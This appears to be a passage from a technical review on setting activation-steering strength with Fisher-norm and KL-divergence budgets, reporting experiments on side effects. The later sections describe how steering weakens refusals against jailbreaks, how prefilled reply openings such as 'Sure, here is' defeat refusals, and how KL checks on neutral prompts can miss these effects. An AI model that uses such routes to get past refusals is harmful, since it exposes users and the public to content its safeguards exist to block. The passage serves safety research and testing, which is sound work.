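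In a small gridworld, a policy could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route and took the upper one 43 percent of the time. Poupart and colleagues steered it toward the upper route with a budget of 0.1 nats per action. They used the same formula to scale three other kinds of change, each trained on the same reward.

| Method | Upper route taken (percent) | Measured KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient steering | 80 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
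| ReFT | 77 | 0.097 ± 0.006 |
| Fine-tuning | 83 | 0.091 ± 0.002 |
| LoRA | 75 | 0.138 ± 0.097 |

For activation steering, ReFT and fine-tuning, the measured divergence came within 10 percent of the budget on states not used in the calculation. LoRA did not, because one of its fitted changes had almost no local curvature. For that change, the formula divides by a number close to zero and returns a strength so large that the quadratic estimate is meaningless. Capping the strength or adding a small constant to vᵀFv would prevent this, much as damping prevents huge steps when inverting a Fisher matrix.

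Poupart and colleagues used chess to test what happens when several vectors share the same policy. They fitted a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers) and gave each vector a budget of 0.1 nats. Here they estimated the curvature without derivatives, by measuring the KL divergence once after adding a thousandth of each vector and once after subtracting it.

All three vectors together caused 0.69 nats, more than twice the sum of their budgets. This can happen because the squared Fisher norm of a sum includes a cross term vᵢᵀFvⱼ for every pair. Three vectors at right angles in the Fisher metric would cause 0.3 nats, and three identical ones would cause 0.9. A total of 0.69 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.65. Staying within a joint budget therefore requires applying the quadratic formula to the combined vector, which here would mean scaling all three by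 about 0.38. The overlap was useful for the task, since the average gain in the correct move's log-probability rose from 0.40 with one vector to 0.80 with all three.

The vectors for a football simulation were again close to the KL budget, at 0.12 nats. One team completed 6.0 passes per match without steering and 29.8 with a vector that rewarded passing. A random vector and ordinary fine-tuning moved the policy by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.10 nats, but the team completed only 5.6 and 4.8 passes. Results varied a lot between matches, but the gap is large. A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, but the effect on behavior depends on the direction of the change.

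These policies choose among a modest number of actions, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely. The formula produces a larger change than intended for unlikely outputs, so the close match in the gridworld is encouraging but may not carry over to language models.

### A guaranteed bound for shorter reasoning

Using an upper bound on an intervention's effect to choose its strength keeps the effect within a set limit, but makes the intervention weaker than the limit allows. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derived such a bound to set the strength of a vector that makes models reason more briefly. The vector is the average difference between activations at the end of concise and wordy solutions to 50 problems, and they add it at every generated token.

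The bound starts from the fact that the Fisher matrix of the logits never has an eigenvalue above ½. The KL divergence is therefore at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change. Let a be the length of the logit change per unit of strength, to first order, and let L limit how fast the Jacobian changes along the vector. Then

KL ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

Azizi and colleagues set a budget of 0.001 nats and solve for the strength, using a safety factor to account for the last term. If the later layers were linear, L would be zero and the strength would be 2√ε/a.

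In the two-token example, a is 1 for both vectors, so a budget of 0.1 nats gives both a strength of 0.63. The exact divergences are 0.049 nats for the likely token and 0.0025 nats for the rare one, or about half and a fortieth of the budget. The divergence never exceeds the budget, but it can fall far below it because the bound assumes the worst-case eigenvalue. This assumption drops the softmax term, so the bound depends only on the Euclidean length of the logit change.

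The calculated strengths were 0.275, 0.46 and 0.50 in three models, and they made reasoning much shorter at almost the same accuracy. On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens per problem and from 88.8 to 89.0 percent correct. In a sweep of strengths on the same model and benchmark, accuracy began to drop close to the calculated strength.

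That agreement is a useful sign, but one model and one benchmark can't show that 0.001 nats is the right budget in general. The experiments measured length and accuracy but not the KL divergence that steering caused. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Azizi and colleagues estimate *a* as the median over 50 hidden states, so half of those states are more sensitive than the calculation assumes. The derivation also treats one activation at a time, whereas the method steers every token, and later tokens attend to the altered activations of earlier ones. Even if each token stayed within 0.001 nats, the total divergence could reach about 1.5 nats over a reply of 1,543 tokens.

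### Dividing a budget across steps

An intervention that acts many times doesn't need the same strength each time. *Steering Without Breaking* works this out for diffusion language models, where the total KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the separate refinement steps. Let s_t be the gain in the target attribute per unit of strength at step t, and c_t the squared Fisher norm of the steering vector there. *Steering Without Breaking* minimizes ½Σc_tα_t² for a required total gain Σs_tα_t, which gives

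α_t ∝ s_t / c_t

Steering should be strongest where it gains the most per unit of cost. This is the natural gradient again, with the steps as coordinates and a diagonal Fisher matrix. For the same total gain, a constant strength causes more KL by a factor of

(Σ s_t²/c_t)(Σ c_t) / (Σ s_t)²

The factor is 1.36 for two equally costly steps with gains of 4 and 1, and 10 for ten equally costly steps with all the gain in one of them. The calculation assumes that steering at one step doesn't change the gains and costs of later steps.

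Real models form different attributes at different times. In MDLM, a diffusion model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half of their growth in the first 2 percent of the steps, while sentiment features took 23 percent. Because s_t and c_t are hard to observe, the method uses the growth of the relevant features as a stand-in for their ratio, and it still sweeps the overall strength. In four models, the schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering did, which is evidence for adjusting strength over time. The experiments did not set a budget in nats.

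### How far the quadratic estimate holds

Picozzi found, in the test described at the start, that the estimate is accurate for small steps in language models. He also tested a more drastic change, which was to remove single features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. In Pythia-410M, he set single active features to zero in 303 cases and measured the resulting KL divergence. The estimate ½dᵀGd, where d is the change from removing the feature, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured values, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation, a measure that doesn't use the output.

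The Fisher estimate ranked these removals almost perfectly. But a high rank correlation doesn't show that its values in nats were right, since an estimate that was always half the true value would rank the removals equally well. The simpler measure also scored high, so the Fisher calculation may not be worth doing for a rough ranking.

In Picozzi's prediction test, the savings gradually fell further short of the prediction as the steering strength rose. Each saving is a ratio of two divergences, so errors that affect both in the same proportion cancel out. The estimate of either divergence alone could therefore be further off than the predicted saving.

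Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic estimate is guaranteed to be accurate. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use, and suppose that the error is at most C times the cube of the step's length. The quadratic term is at least ½m times the squared length, so the error stays below a fraction η of it for steps no longer than

ηm / (2C)

The test used a synthetic softmax model small enough that the direction of least KL could be computed exactly. Across three versions of the model, with 300 cases each, the median step was between 82 and 1,183 times as long as the radius allows. Even so, the Fisher direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact one. The radius is tiny because it combines the least sensitive direction with the worst possible error, and few steps meet both conditions.

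The test supports using the Fisher matrix to choose an intervention's direction well outside the guaranteed range, but not its strength, at least for the modest concept change it covered. For the rare token in the worked example, there is only one logit to change, so the direction is trivially correct, but the strength is wrong by a factor of 1.7 and the KL divergence by a factor of almost six.

### Searching for the strength directly

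One can instead store the unsteered model's predictions on a set of prompts, run the steered model on the same prompts at a trial strength, and compute the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions. One then adjusts the strength and repeats the steered run until the average KL divergence matches the budget.

The Fisher formula gives a reasonable starting strength. For the rare token, this is 4.49, which yields a KL of 0.59 nats when the target is 0.1. If KL grew exactly with the square of the strength, multiplying the strength by √(0.1/0.59) would reach the target. This gives 1.85, which yields only 0.034 nats. Linear interpolation between these two results on logarithmic axes gives 2.59, which yields 0.091 nats. After three measurements, the error has fallen from nearly 500 percent to 9 percent.

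At the last hidden state, such a search always works in principle, because the KL divergence from the original prediction is the gap between a convex curve and its tangent, and so never falls as the strength grows. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers. The plateau that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found also means that the divergence produced by a vector may never reach a large budget. It is therefore safer to start with a small strength, increase it gradually, and stop when the divergence first reaches the budget.

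Existing methods use parts of this procedure. TRPO shortens its step when the measured divergence is too large, and Poupart and colleagues propose the same correction for their formula. The FishBack experiments searched for the strength that reached a target concept probability instead of a KL budget, which makes methods easy to compare but does not limit the disturbance.

A search can also use whichever divergence the user cares about, such as the KL on safety prompts or the KL of whole replies. The KL of whole replies can be estimated by sampling replies from the steered model and averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities under the steered and original models.

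For a single vector, the Fisher estimate saves little work. In the chess experiment, estimating the curvature required running the steered policy at tiny strengths, and a run at the intended strength takes the same computation. At tiny strengths, rounding error can also easily be larger than the KL divergence being measured. For example, a strength of 0.001 on the rare token produces a divergence of about 5 billionths of a nat. Computing the variance of the logit change instead avoids this problem.

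The estimate saves far more computation when there are many possible interventions. For three vectors, six numbers (three squared norms and three cross terms) give the estimated KL of every mixture, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths per vector would take 1,000 runs. The estimate can also rank thousands of features or candidate vectors before anyone tests the best few. It is also useful in optimizations such as MISVO, whose penalty needs a gradient at every step. In all these cases, a few measured divergences at the end can correct the final strength.

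### One strength for many prompts

People usually want to use one strength for every prompt. If they average the Fisher matrix over a set of prompts, as Poupart and colleagues do over recorded game states, the budget limits only the average KL divergence across that set.

Suppose one unit of a vector raises a token's logit by 1 on two prompts, where its probability is 0.5 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The average squared Fisher norm is 0.13, so a budget of 0.1 nats gives a strength of 1.24. At that strength, the exact divergences are 0.18 and 0.012 nats. Their average is close to the budget, but the first is 15 times the second.

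A more cautious user could compute the squared Fisher norm separately for each prompt and use a high percentile in the formula instead of the average. With the 95th percentile, the estimated divergence would stay within the budget on 95 percent of the prompts. In the two-prompt example, using the larger squared norm lowers the strength to 0.89 and the divergences to 0.097 and 0.005 nats. However, a few sensitive prompts would then weaken the steering on every prompt.

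Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the shifting peaks that strength should adapt to the prompt. But if the Fisher formula sets the strength using the same budget for every prompt, the push is strongest where the model is most certain. For example, a vector meant to change a model's tone might also raise the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by 1 per unit of strength. If the model refuses 99 percent of the time, the numbers are the same as for the rare token: a budget of 0.1 nats gives a strength of 4.49, and the model complies 47 percent of the time. If it refuses 99.99 percent of the time, the same budget gives a strength of about 45, the model almost always complies, and the actual divergence is more than 35 nats.

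The shared strength of 1.24 would have raised compliance only from 1 to 3.4 percent on the first of these prompts, and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent on the second. Anyone who sets the strength separately for each prompt therefore needs to cap it or measure the KL divergence on that prompt before the model replies.

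## Does a fixed Fisher size make steering safer and more predictable?

If we scale every steering vector to the same Fisher norm, or to the same measured KL divergence, the output moves by a known amount almost by definition, though for large steps we have to correct the quadratic estimate with a measurement. The intended behavior might also move by a known amount, and harmful side effects might stay small, but both of these claims need separate evidence.

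### What a KL limit rules out

The best argument that a KL limit makes steering safe comes from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a KL divergence of K nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). With a limit of 0.1 nats on the distribution over whole replies, steering can raise the probability of a harmful reply by at most about 22 percentage points. Unlike a benchmark, the limit covers every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to test for.

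This guarantee weakens quickly as the total budget grows. A budget of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1.6 nats over 16 tokens, at which point the guarantee allows a change of up to 89 points. Beyond 20 tokens, the total exceeds 2 nats and the inequality no longer limits the change.

A very strict budget also restricts the behavior that steering is meant to change. Keeping every change below one percentage point requires a limit of 0.0002 nats per reply, and the inequality then limits the intended change on the same prompts to one point too. A strict limit is therefore useful only on prompts that the steering isn't meant to affect.

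Harmful replies are usually rare before steering, and a limit of 22 points is very loose for a rare event. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and steering raises this to once in 100 without changing the relative probabilities of the other replies. Harmful replies become 100 times as common, but the KL divergence from the original distribution to the steered one is only 0.0095 nats.

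The table shows how much the probability of a harmful reply can rise when the divergence over the whole reply is limited to 0.1 nats, for each order of measuring the divergence.

| Probability before steering | Highest probability, KL from original to steered | Highest probability, KL from steered to original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 72% |
| 1% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9.6% | 2.3% |

As the comparison of dual and Euclidean steering showed, KL from the steered distribution to the original penalizes increases in previously rare outputs more heavily than the reverse KL does. It gives 0.036 nats for the hundredfold increase. It is therefore the better measure for anyone worried about rare harms. The Fisher norm can't distinguish between the two KLs, because they are equal to second order.

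### Equal KL, unequal effects

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the intended behavior changes at a fixed KL, to test whether a steering vector works because of the concept it is named after or whether any disturbance of the same size would do. The usual control is a random vector of equal length, but this may change the output much less, so the steering vector can look better simply because it changes the output more.

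For a small step along v with a KL budget of κ nats, the change in a behavior score s is about

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where F is the Fisher matrix for activations, averaged over the reference prompts. Fixing κ fixes the first factor. The second depends on the direction of v and is largest for the natural gradient. A KL budget therefore sets a ceiling on the effect, and the direction determines how much of that ceiling a vector reaches and with which sign.

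The main experiment used a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. For each vector, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength that gave a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, measured from the unsteered model to the steered one with a horizon of 16 tokens. They did not use the behavior scores in this search, so they could not tune the strengths to improve the result. They then measured how much each vector raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the alternative on 128 questions.

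They compared the CAA vector with 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds: random directions in the whole activation space, random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most, and directions made by repeating the CAA calculation after randomly swapping the positive and negative example in each pair. The table groups the controls by their cosine similarity to the CAA vector, and the groups listed contain 846 of the 960.

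| Average cosine with the CAA vector | Number of directions | Average change in score | Share of the CAA vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (CAA itself) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

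At nearly the same KL, the average effect ranged from −80 to +97 percent of the CAA vector's. A vector's Fisher size therefore poorly predicts its effect on the behavior. It doesn't even determine the sign of the effect, since v and −v have the same Fisher norm. Reversing the CAA vector changed the score by −3.90.

In the table, directions almost perpendicular to the CAA vector still had more than a quarter of its effect, so part of the gain is a response to disturbance in general. A direction with a cosine of only 0.3 had nearly three quarters of the effect. Anisotropy could explain the second result. Suppose only movement along the CAA vector changes the score, and a unit step in any perpendicular direction has a tenth of the squared Fisher norm of a unit step along the CAA vector. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 then has to be much longer than the CAA vector to reach the same KL, and it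 has 71 percent of the CAA vector's effect. If the Fisher norm were the same in all directions, it would have 30 percent.

The effect also varied widely between questions. The CAA vector raised the score by 4.23 on average, but the score fell by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. Luo and colleagues had set a strict test in advance, which required the vector to beat all three kinds of control both on average and on the worst-affected questions. The vector failed because on average it beat both kinds of random direction but not the directions rebuilt from swapped pairs, and on the worst-affected questions it beat none of the controls. They caution that the test may have had little power to detect an advantage on those questions.

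The table describes one behavior at one layer of one model, and the researchers decided to analyze cosines only after seeing the results. But the fixed KL budget alone could not have predicted the size of the effect across models either. Vectors that made a model continue English text in French raised the relevant score by 12.5 in Qwen3-14B and by 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though scores in different models may not be on the same scale.

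### Results that did not transfer

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 new questions based on a fact-checking dataset, using vectors built from separate examples in the same dataset. The average margin of the intended answer rose by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B and fell by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

Another test checked whether the vectors made models more truthful or just more inclined to disagree. It used 64 science facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Two models were each scored in two ways, giving four results. In all four, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the figure that papers on sycophancy normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, so the models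 had become more inclined to disagree with users in general. In the fourth, Qwen with multiple-choice scoring, accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7 to 78.1 percent even though the score for the correct answer rose.

The results differed again for free-form answers, which three people rated. When the user was wrong, the share of replies that stated the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek but by only 2 in Qwen, which was within the margin of error. Qwen had done better on the multiple-choice scores.

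Luo and colleagues conclude that matched KL fixes an "operating point rather than a dose". KL did grow with roughly the square of the strength, as the theory implies, but the effect on behavior per unit of √KL was not constant. Even for a single vector, we therefore can't predict the effect at 0.4 nats from the effect measured at 0.1, as we could with a dose. Matched KL does provide a fair basis for comparing vectors.

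### Side effects on other behaviors

Side effects of steering are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviors. Between a third and a half of all pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviors besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

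Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Ong and colleagues scaled vectors by activation length, and at ordinary lengths random directions may do little because their Fisher norm is small. Random directions had sizable effects in the SteerCheck experiment, where every vector was long enough to cause 0.1 nats of divergence.

The side effect of steering that matters most for safety is a change in which requests the model refuses. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to steer four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they included examples of such requests. They then tested the steered models on general knowledge, on plainly harmful requests, and on the same harmful requests preceded by jailbreak text, which is written to get around a model's refusals.

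The table gives their results for the vector closest to CAA, a difference of average activations. Each cell shows the score before and after steering, in percent.

| Model | Complies with harmless requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Minimum KL on jailbreaks (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 0.17 |
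| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 0.05 |

Steering caused no statistically significant change in general knowledge, and the models mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests, but every model became less safe against jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests, where the steering vector encourages compliance. Similarly, when they steered models to rely more on a supplied document, ordinary performance held up, but the models became easier to distract with irrelevant text.

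Goyal and Daumé didn't measure KL, but we can calculate a minimum from the safety scores. Reducing each reply to "safe" or "unsafe" can only lower the divergence, so if the scores are shares of safe replies, the average whole-reply KL from the original model is at least the value in the last column. A limit of 0.1 nats per reply on jailbreak prompts would then have ruled out this vector in Llama-3.1-8B, but it might have allowed the damage in the other models. A limit on KL for ordinary instructions doesn't limit KL on jailbreak prompts, and the small changes on the standard tests suggest that it would have allowed most of the harm.

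### Repairing a vector that weakens refusals

Vectors unrelated to refusal can also weaken it. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) built CAA vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They tested each vector at strength 1 on harmful requests, both plain and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, first on average and then for the worst combination of vector and attack.

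| Harmful requests answered (percent), average / worst | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

The worst cases are much worse than the average case. In Llama, steering raised the average by 11 points and the worst case by more than 46.

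The sign of the vector also matters. One jailbreak asks the model to play a character without rules. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering at strength +1 raised this jailbreak's success rate by 33 points, while steering at −1 lowered it by 13. Both interventions have the same Fisher norm, so no limit on Fisher size could have allowed the safer one and blocked the other.

The last row of the table shows a repair by Li and Kasneci, who learn a single direction and subtract the steering vector's component along it. They choose the direction to restore refusals while keeping the vector's effect on the intended behavior almost the same and without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

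They measure lost refusals with part of a KL divergence. On harmful prompts, they sum p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over only the tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot", where p is the unsteered model's distribution and q is the steered model's. If the model starts a reply with such a token 99 percent of the time and steering cuts this to 50 percent, the sum is about 0.68 nats. The sum is negative if steering makes refusals more likely, so it depends on the direction of the change, unlike the Fisher norm.

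The repaired vectors had, on average, 105 percent of the original effect on behavior in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used to find the direction. Without the two constraints, false refusals in one Llama test rose by 50 points, so a nearly useless model would have scored well if only refusals of harmful requests had been measured.

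This is good evidence that measuring divergence on the right prompts and tokens can reveal lost refusals. It also shows that harm can come from one removable component of a vector, in which case weakening the whole vector unnecessarily reduces the intended effect.

The harmful component is hard to find. Earlier work identified a refusal direction, along which a model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector's cosine with this direction strongly predicts its effect on jailbreak success. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal across a much wider range of behaviors. Removing the refusal direction also helped only modestly in the table above, so a low cosine is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

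Ong and colleagues propose a better way to forecast side effects. They use unsteered text to estimate how a step at one layer changes activations a few layers later, then apply a linear probe for each behavior at that later layer. In 68 to 78 percent of cases, this correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior. The calculation resembles the Jacobian step behind the Fisher norm, but it gives a signed estimate for each behavior instead of one total for the whole output. The signed estimates are more informative for a safety check, but they are wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often to replace testing.

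### A KL limit in practice

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how a KL limit affects safety. The paper applies five steering methods to three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measures side effects on 17 datasets in seven areas. Its standard procedure discards candidate vectors that change the output on ordinary instructions by an average KL of more than 0.1. The paper also runs the experiments without this check.

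Without the check, side effects often more than doubled. Steering toward harmfulness or away from hallucination was at least as effective without it, so the check reduces some of the intended effect along with the side effects. The reduction in side effects may come partly from choosing weaker interventions, which a limit on Euclidean length would also do. Siu and colleagues did not test such a limit.

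Substantial side effects remained even with the check. Making models answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent on average, but social behaviors and moral or political judgments changed far more, by over 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who checked only KL on ordinary instructions and a reasoning benchmark could have missed these side effects.

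Restricting when the vector is added sometimes worked better than restricting its size. Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt resembles those it is meant for. For harmfulness, this was as effective as steering without the KL check, and its side effects were closer to those of steering with the check. But when they used it to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became partly jailbroken and much more biased.

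Aggregate scores can hide side effects in another way. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic.

### The choice of reference prompts

A KL limit applies only to the prompts used to measure it. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model's behavior can change on other prompts. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes a model so that steering changes its answers to ordinary questions as little as possible. During training, they add random steering vectors and penalize the KL divergence from the original, unsteered model. They then steer the trained model toward harmlessness.

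Steering Llama-2-chat-7B at a strength of −0.5 cut its general helpfulness on a ten-point scale from 6.53 to 6.05 in the original model, but only to 6.43 in the trained model. Jailbreaks succeeded 20.3 percent of the time without steering, 19.3 percent with steering in the original model and 17.7 percent with steering in the trained model. At a stronger setting, steering reduced the success of another attack to 74 percent in both models, although the trained model stayed more helpful. Ordinary fine-tuning on human preferences worked better against jailbreaks than steering, reducing their success to 14.3 percent on its own.

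Training reduced the effect of steering on ordinary questions without weakening it on jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the difference between jailbreaks and the questions used in training. The remaining effect was desirable because the vector promoted harmlessness, but a vector that promotes compliance could pass a KL check on ordinary questions and still affect jailbreaks.

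Matching vectors by KL on neutral prompts can even make this problem worse, because it scales a vector up most when its effects lie mostly outside those prompts. Suppose two vectors of equal length have squared Fisher norms of 0.2 and 0.002 on neutral prompts, and both have a squared Fisher norm of 0.2 on jailbreaks. A budget of 0.1 nats gives the first vector a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 10. On jailbreaks, the estimated KL is then 0.1 nats for the first but 10 nats for the second. Matching by length would have given both vectors the same strength, and so the same estimated KL on jailbreaks.

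Adding harmful requests to the reference set helps, but plain ones may not be enough. In Li and Kasneci's tests at a strength of +1, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose by 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 in Qwen2.5-14B. When the prompt also told the model not to use the usual refusal phrases, the increases were 24 and 21 points. The reference set therefore needs jailbreaks as well. Each group of prompts also needs its own limit, because a single average would let many harmless prompts outweigh a few dangerous ones. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

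One could also measure KL on the user's actual prompt, which removes the need for reference prompts. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) compares the steered and unsteered next-token distributions at several strengths for each token the model writes, and uses the largest strength that keeps the KL below a threshold. But a small KL can still allow a large change in the probability of a rare event. If a model refuses 99 percent of the time, a KL of 0.1 nats at the first token is enough to raise the chance of compliance from 1 to 13 percent, and the KL limit applies separately to each later token, so steering can shift those too.

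### Effects that appear only in later tokens

Many checks cover only the start of a reply. The KL check used by Siu and colleagues uses the distribution at the last position of the prompt, which determines the first token of the reply. This can work for refusals if the prompts are suitable, because refusals usually show up in the first few tokens, but flattery or an attempt to prolong the conversation may appear only several sentences later. SteerCheck covers 16 tokens, which is still only about one sentence.

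Measuring more tokens isn't sufficient if the text comes from the unsteered model, as it did in the MISVO experiments. For example, a model might begin a reply to a dangerous question with "Sure, here is" only once in 10,000 attempts, then give real instructions half the time and refuse the other half. Suppose steering doesn't change how often that opening appears but raises the chance of real instructions after it to 99 percent. The divergence at that point is 1.6 nats, but it adds only 0.00016 nats to the whole-reply KL, and a few hundred sampled replies would probably not include the opening at all.

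For an ordinary user, the total risk in this example is still tiny. But some systems let users write the beginning of the model's reply, so an attacker can supply the rare opening directly. In Stickland and colleagues' tests, this method succeeded against unsteered Llama-2-chat-7B 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for their written jailbreaks. A test for this weakness has to start from such openings, because sampling from either model will seldom produce them.

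### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare refusals, truthfulness and worst cases between steering vectors scaled by Fisher norm and the same vectors scaled by length. The closest experiments made different comparisons. Entesari and colleagues compared Fisher and Euclidean penalties, but the two penalties allowed very different amounts of KL, and the experiment did not measure safety. Siu and colleagues compared a KL limit with no limit. FishBack and Picozzi's experiments, including those on sycophancy, compared directions at an equal effect on behavior, which tests how to choose a vector, not how to set its size.

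A fair test could use about 50 steering vectors for ordinary purposes such as tone, brevity or honesty, along with their negatives. One version would give every vector the same length relative to the activations at its layer, and the other would scale each vector to cause the same KL on neutral prompts. The experimenters would choose the common length so that both versions had the same average KL, since otherwise one would just be weaker. As in SteerCheck, they would fix all strengths before looking at any behavior.

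They would then generate whole replies and measure the intended behavior, as well as refusals of harmful requests (with and without jailbreaks) and of harmless ones. When measuring truthfulness, they would also need to count how often the model declines to answer, because a model can score well by declining. In *IDEEA* (2026), one steering method raised the rate of truthful answers in Llama 2 7B, but refusals grew to 31 percent of all answers.

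If the Fisher rule makes steering more predictable, the intended effect should vary less from vector to vector than under the length rule. The model should also answer fewer harmful requests under the worst vectors, at the same average effect on the intended behavior, if the Fisher rule makes steering safer. Averages alone could hide the difference, as they did for Llama in Li and Kasneci's results. Rare harms also take many samples to detect. If 1 percent of replies to a prompt are harmful, the experimenters would need about 300 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

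The outcome is hard to predict. The Fisher rule would shorten the vectors that disturb neutral text the most, which should prevent some of the worst failures of a fixed length. But it would lengthen vectors that hardly affect neutral text, including any that mainly affect jailbreaks. A third version of the experiment could separate these effects by setting each vector's strength with two limits, one on neutral prompts and one on harmful requests with jailbreaks, and then testing it on held-out attacks.
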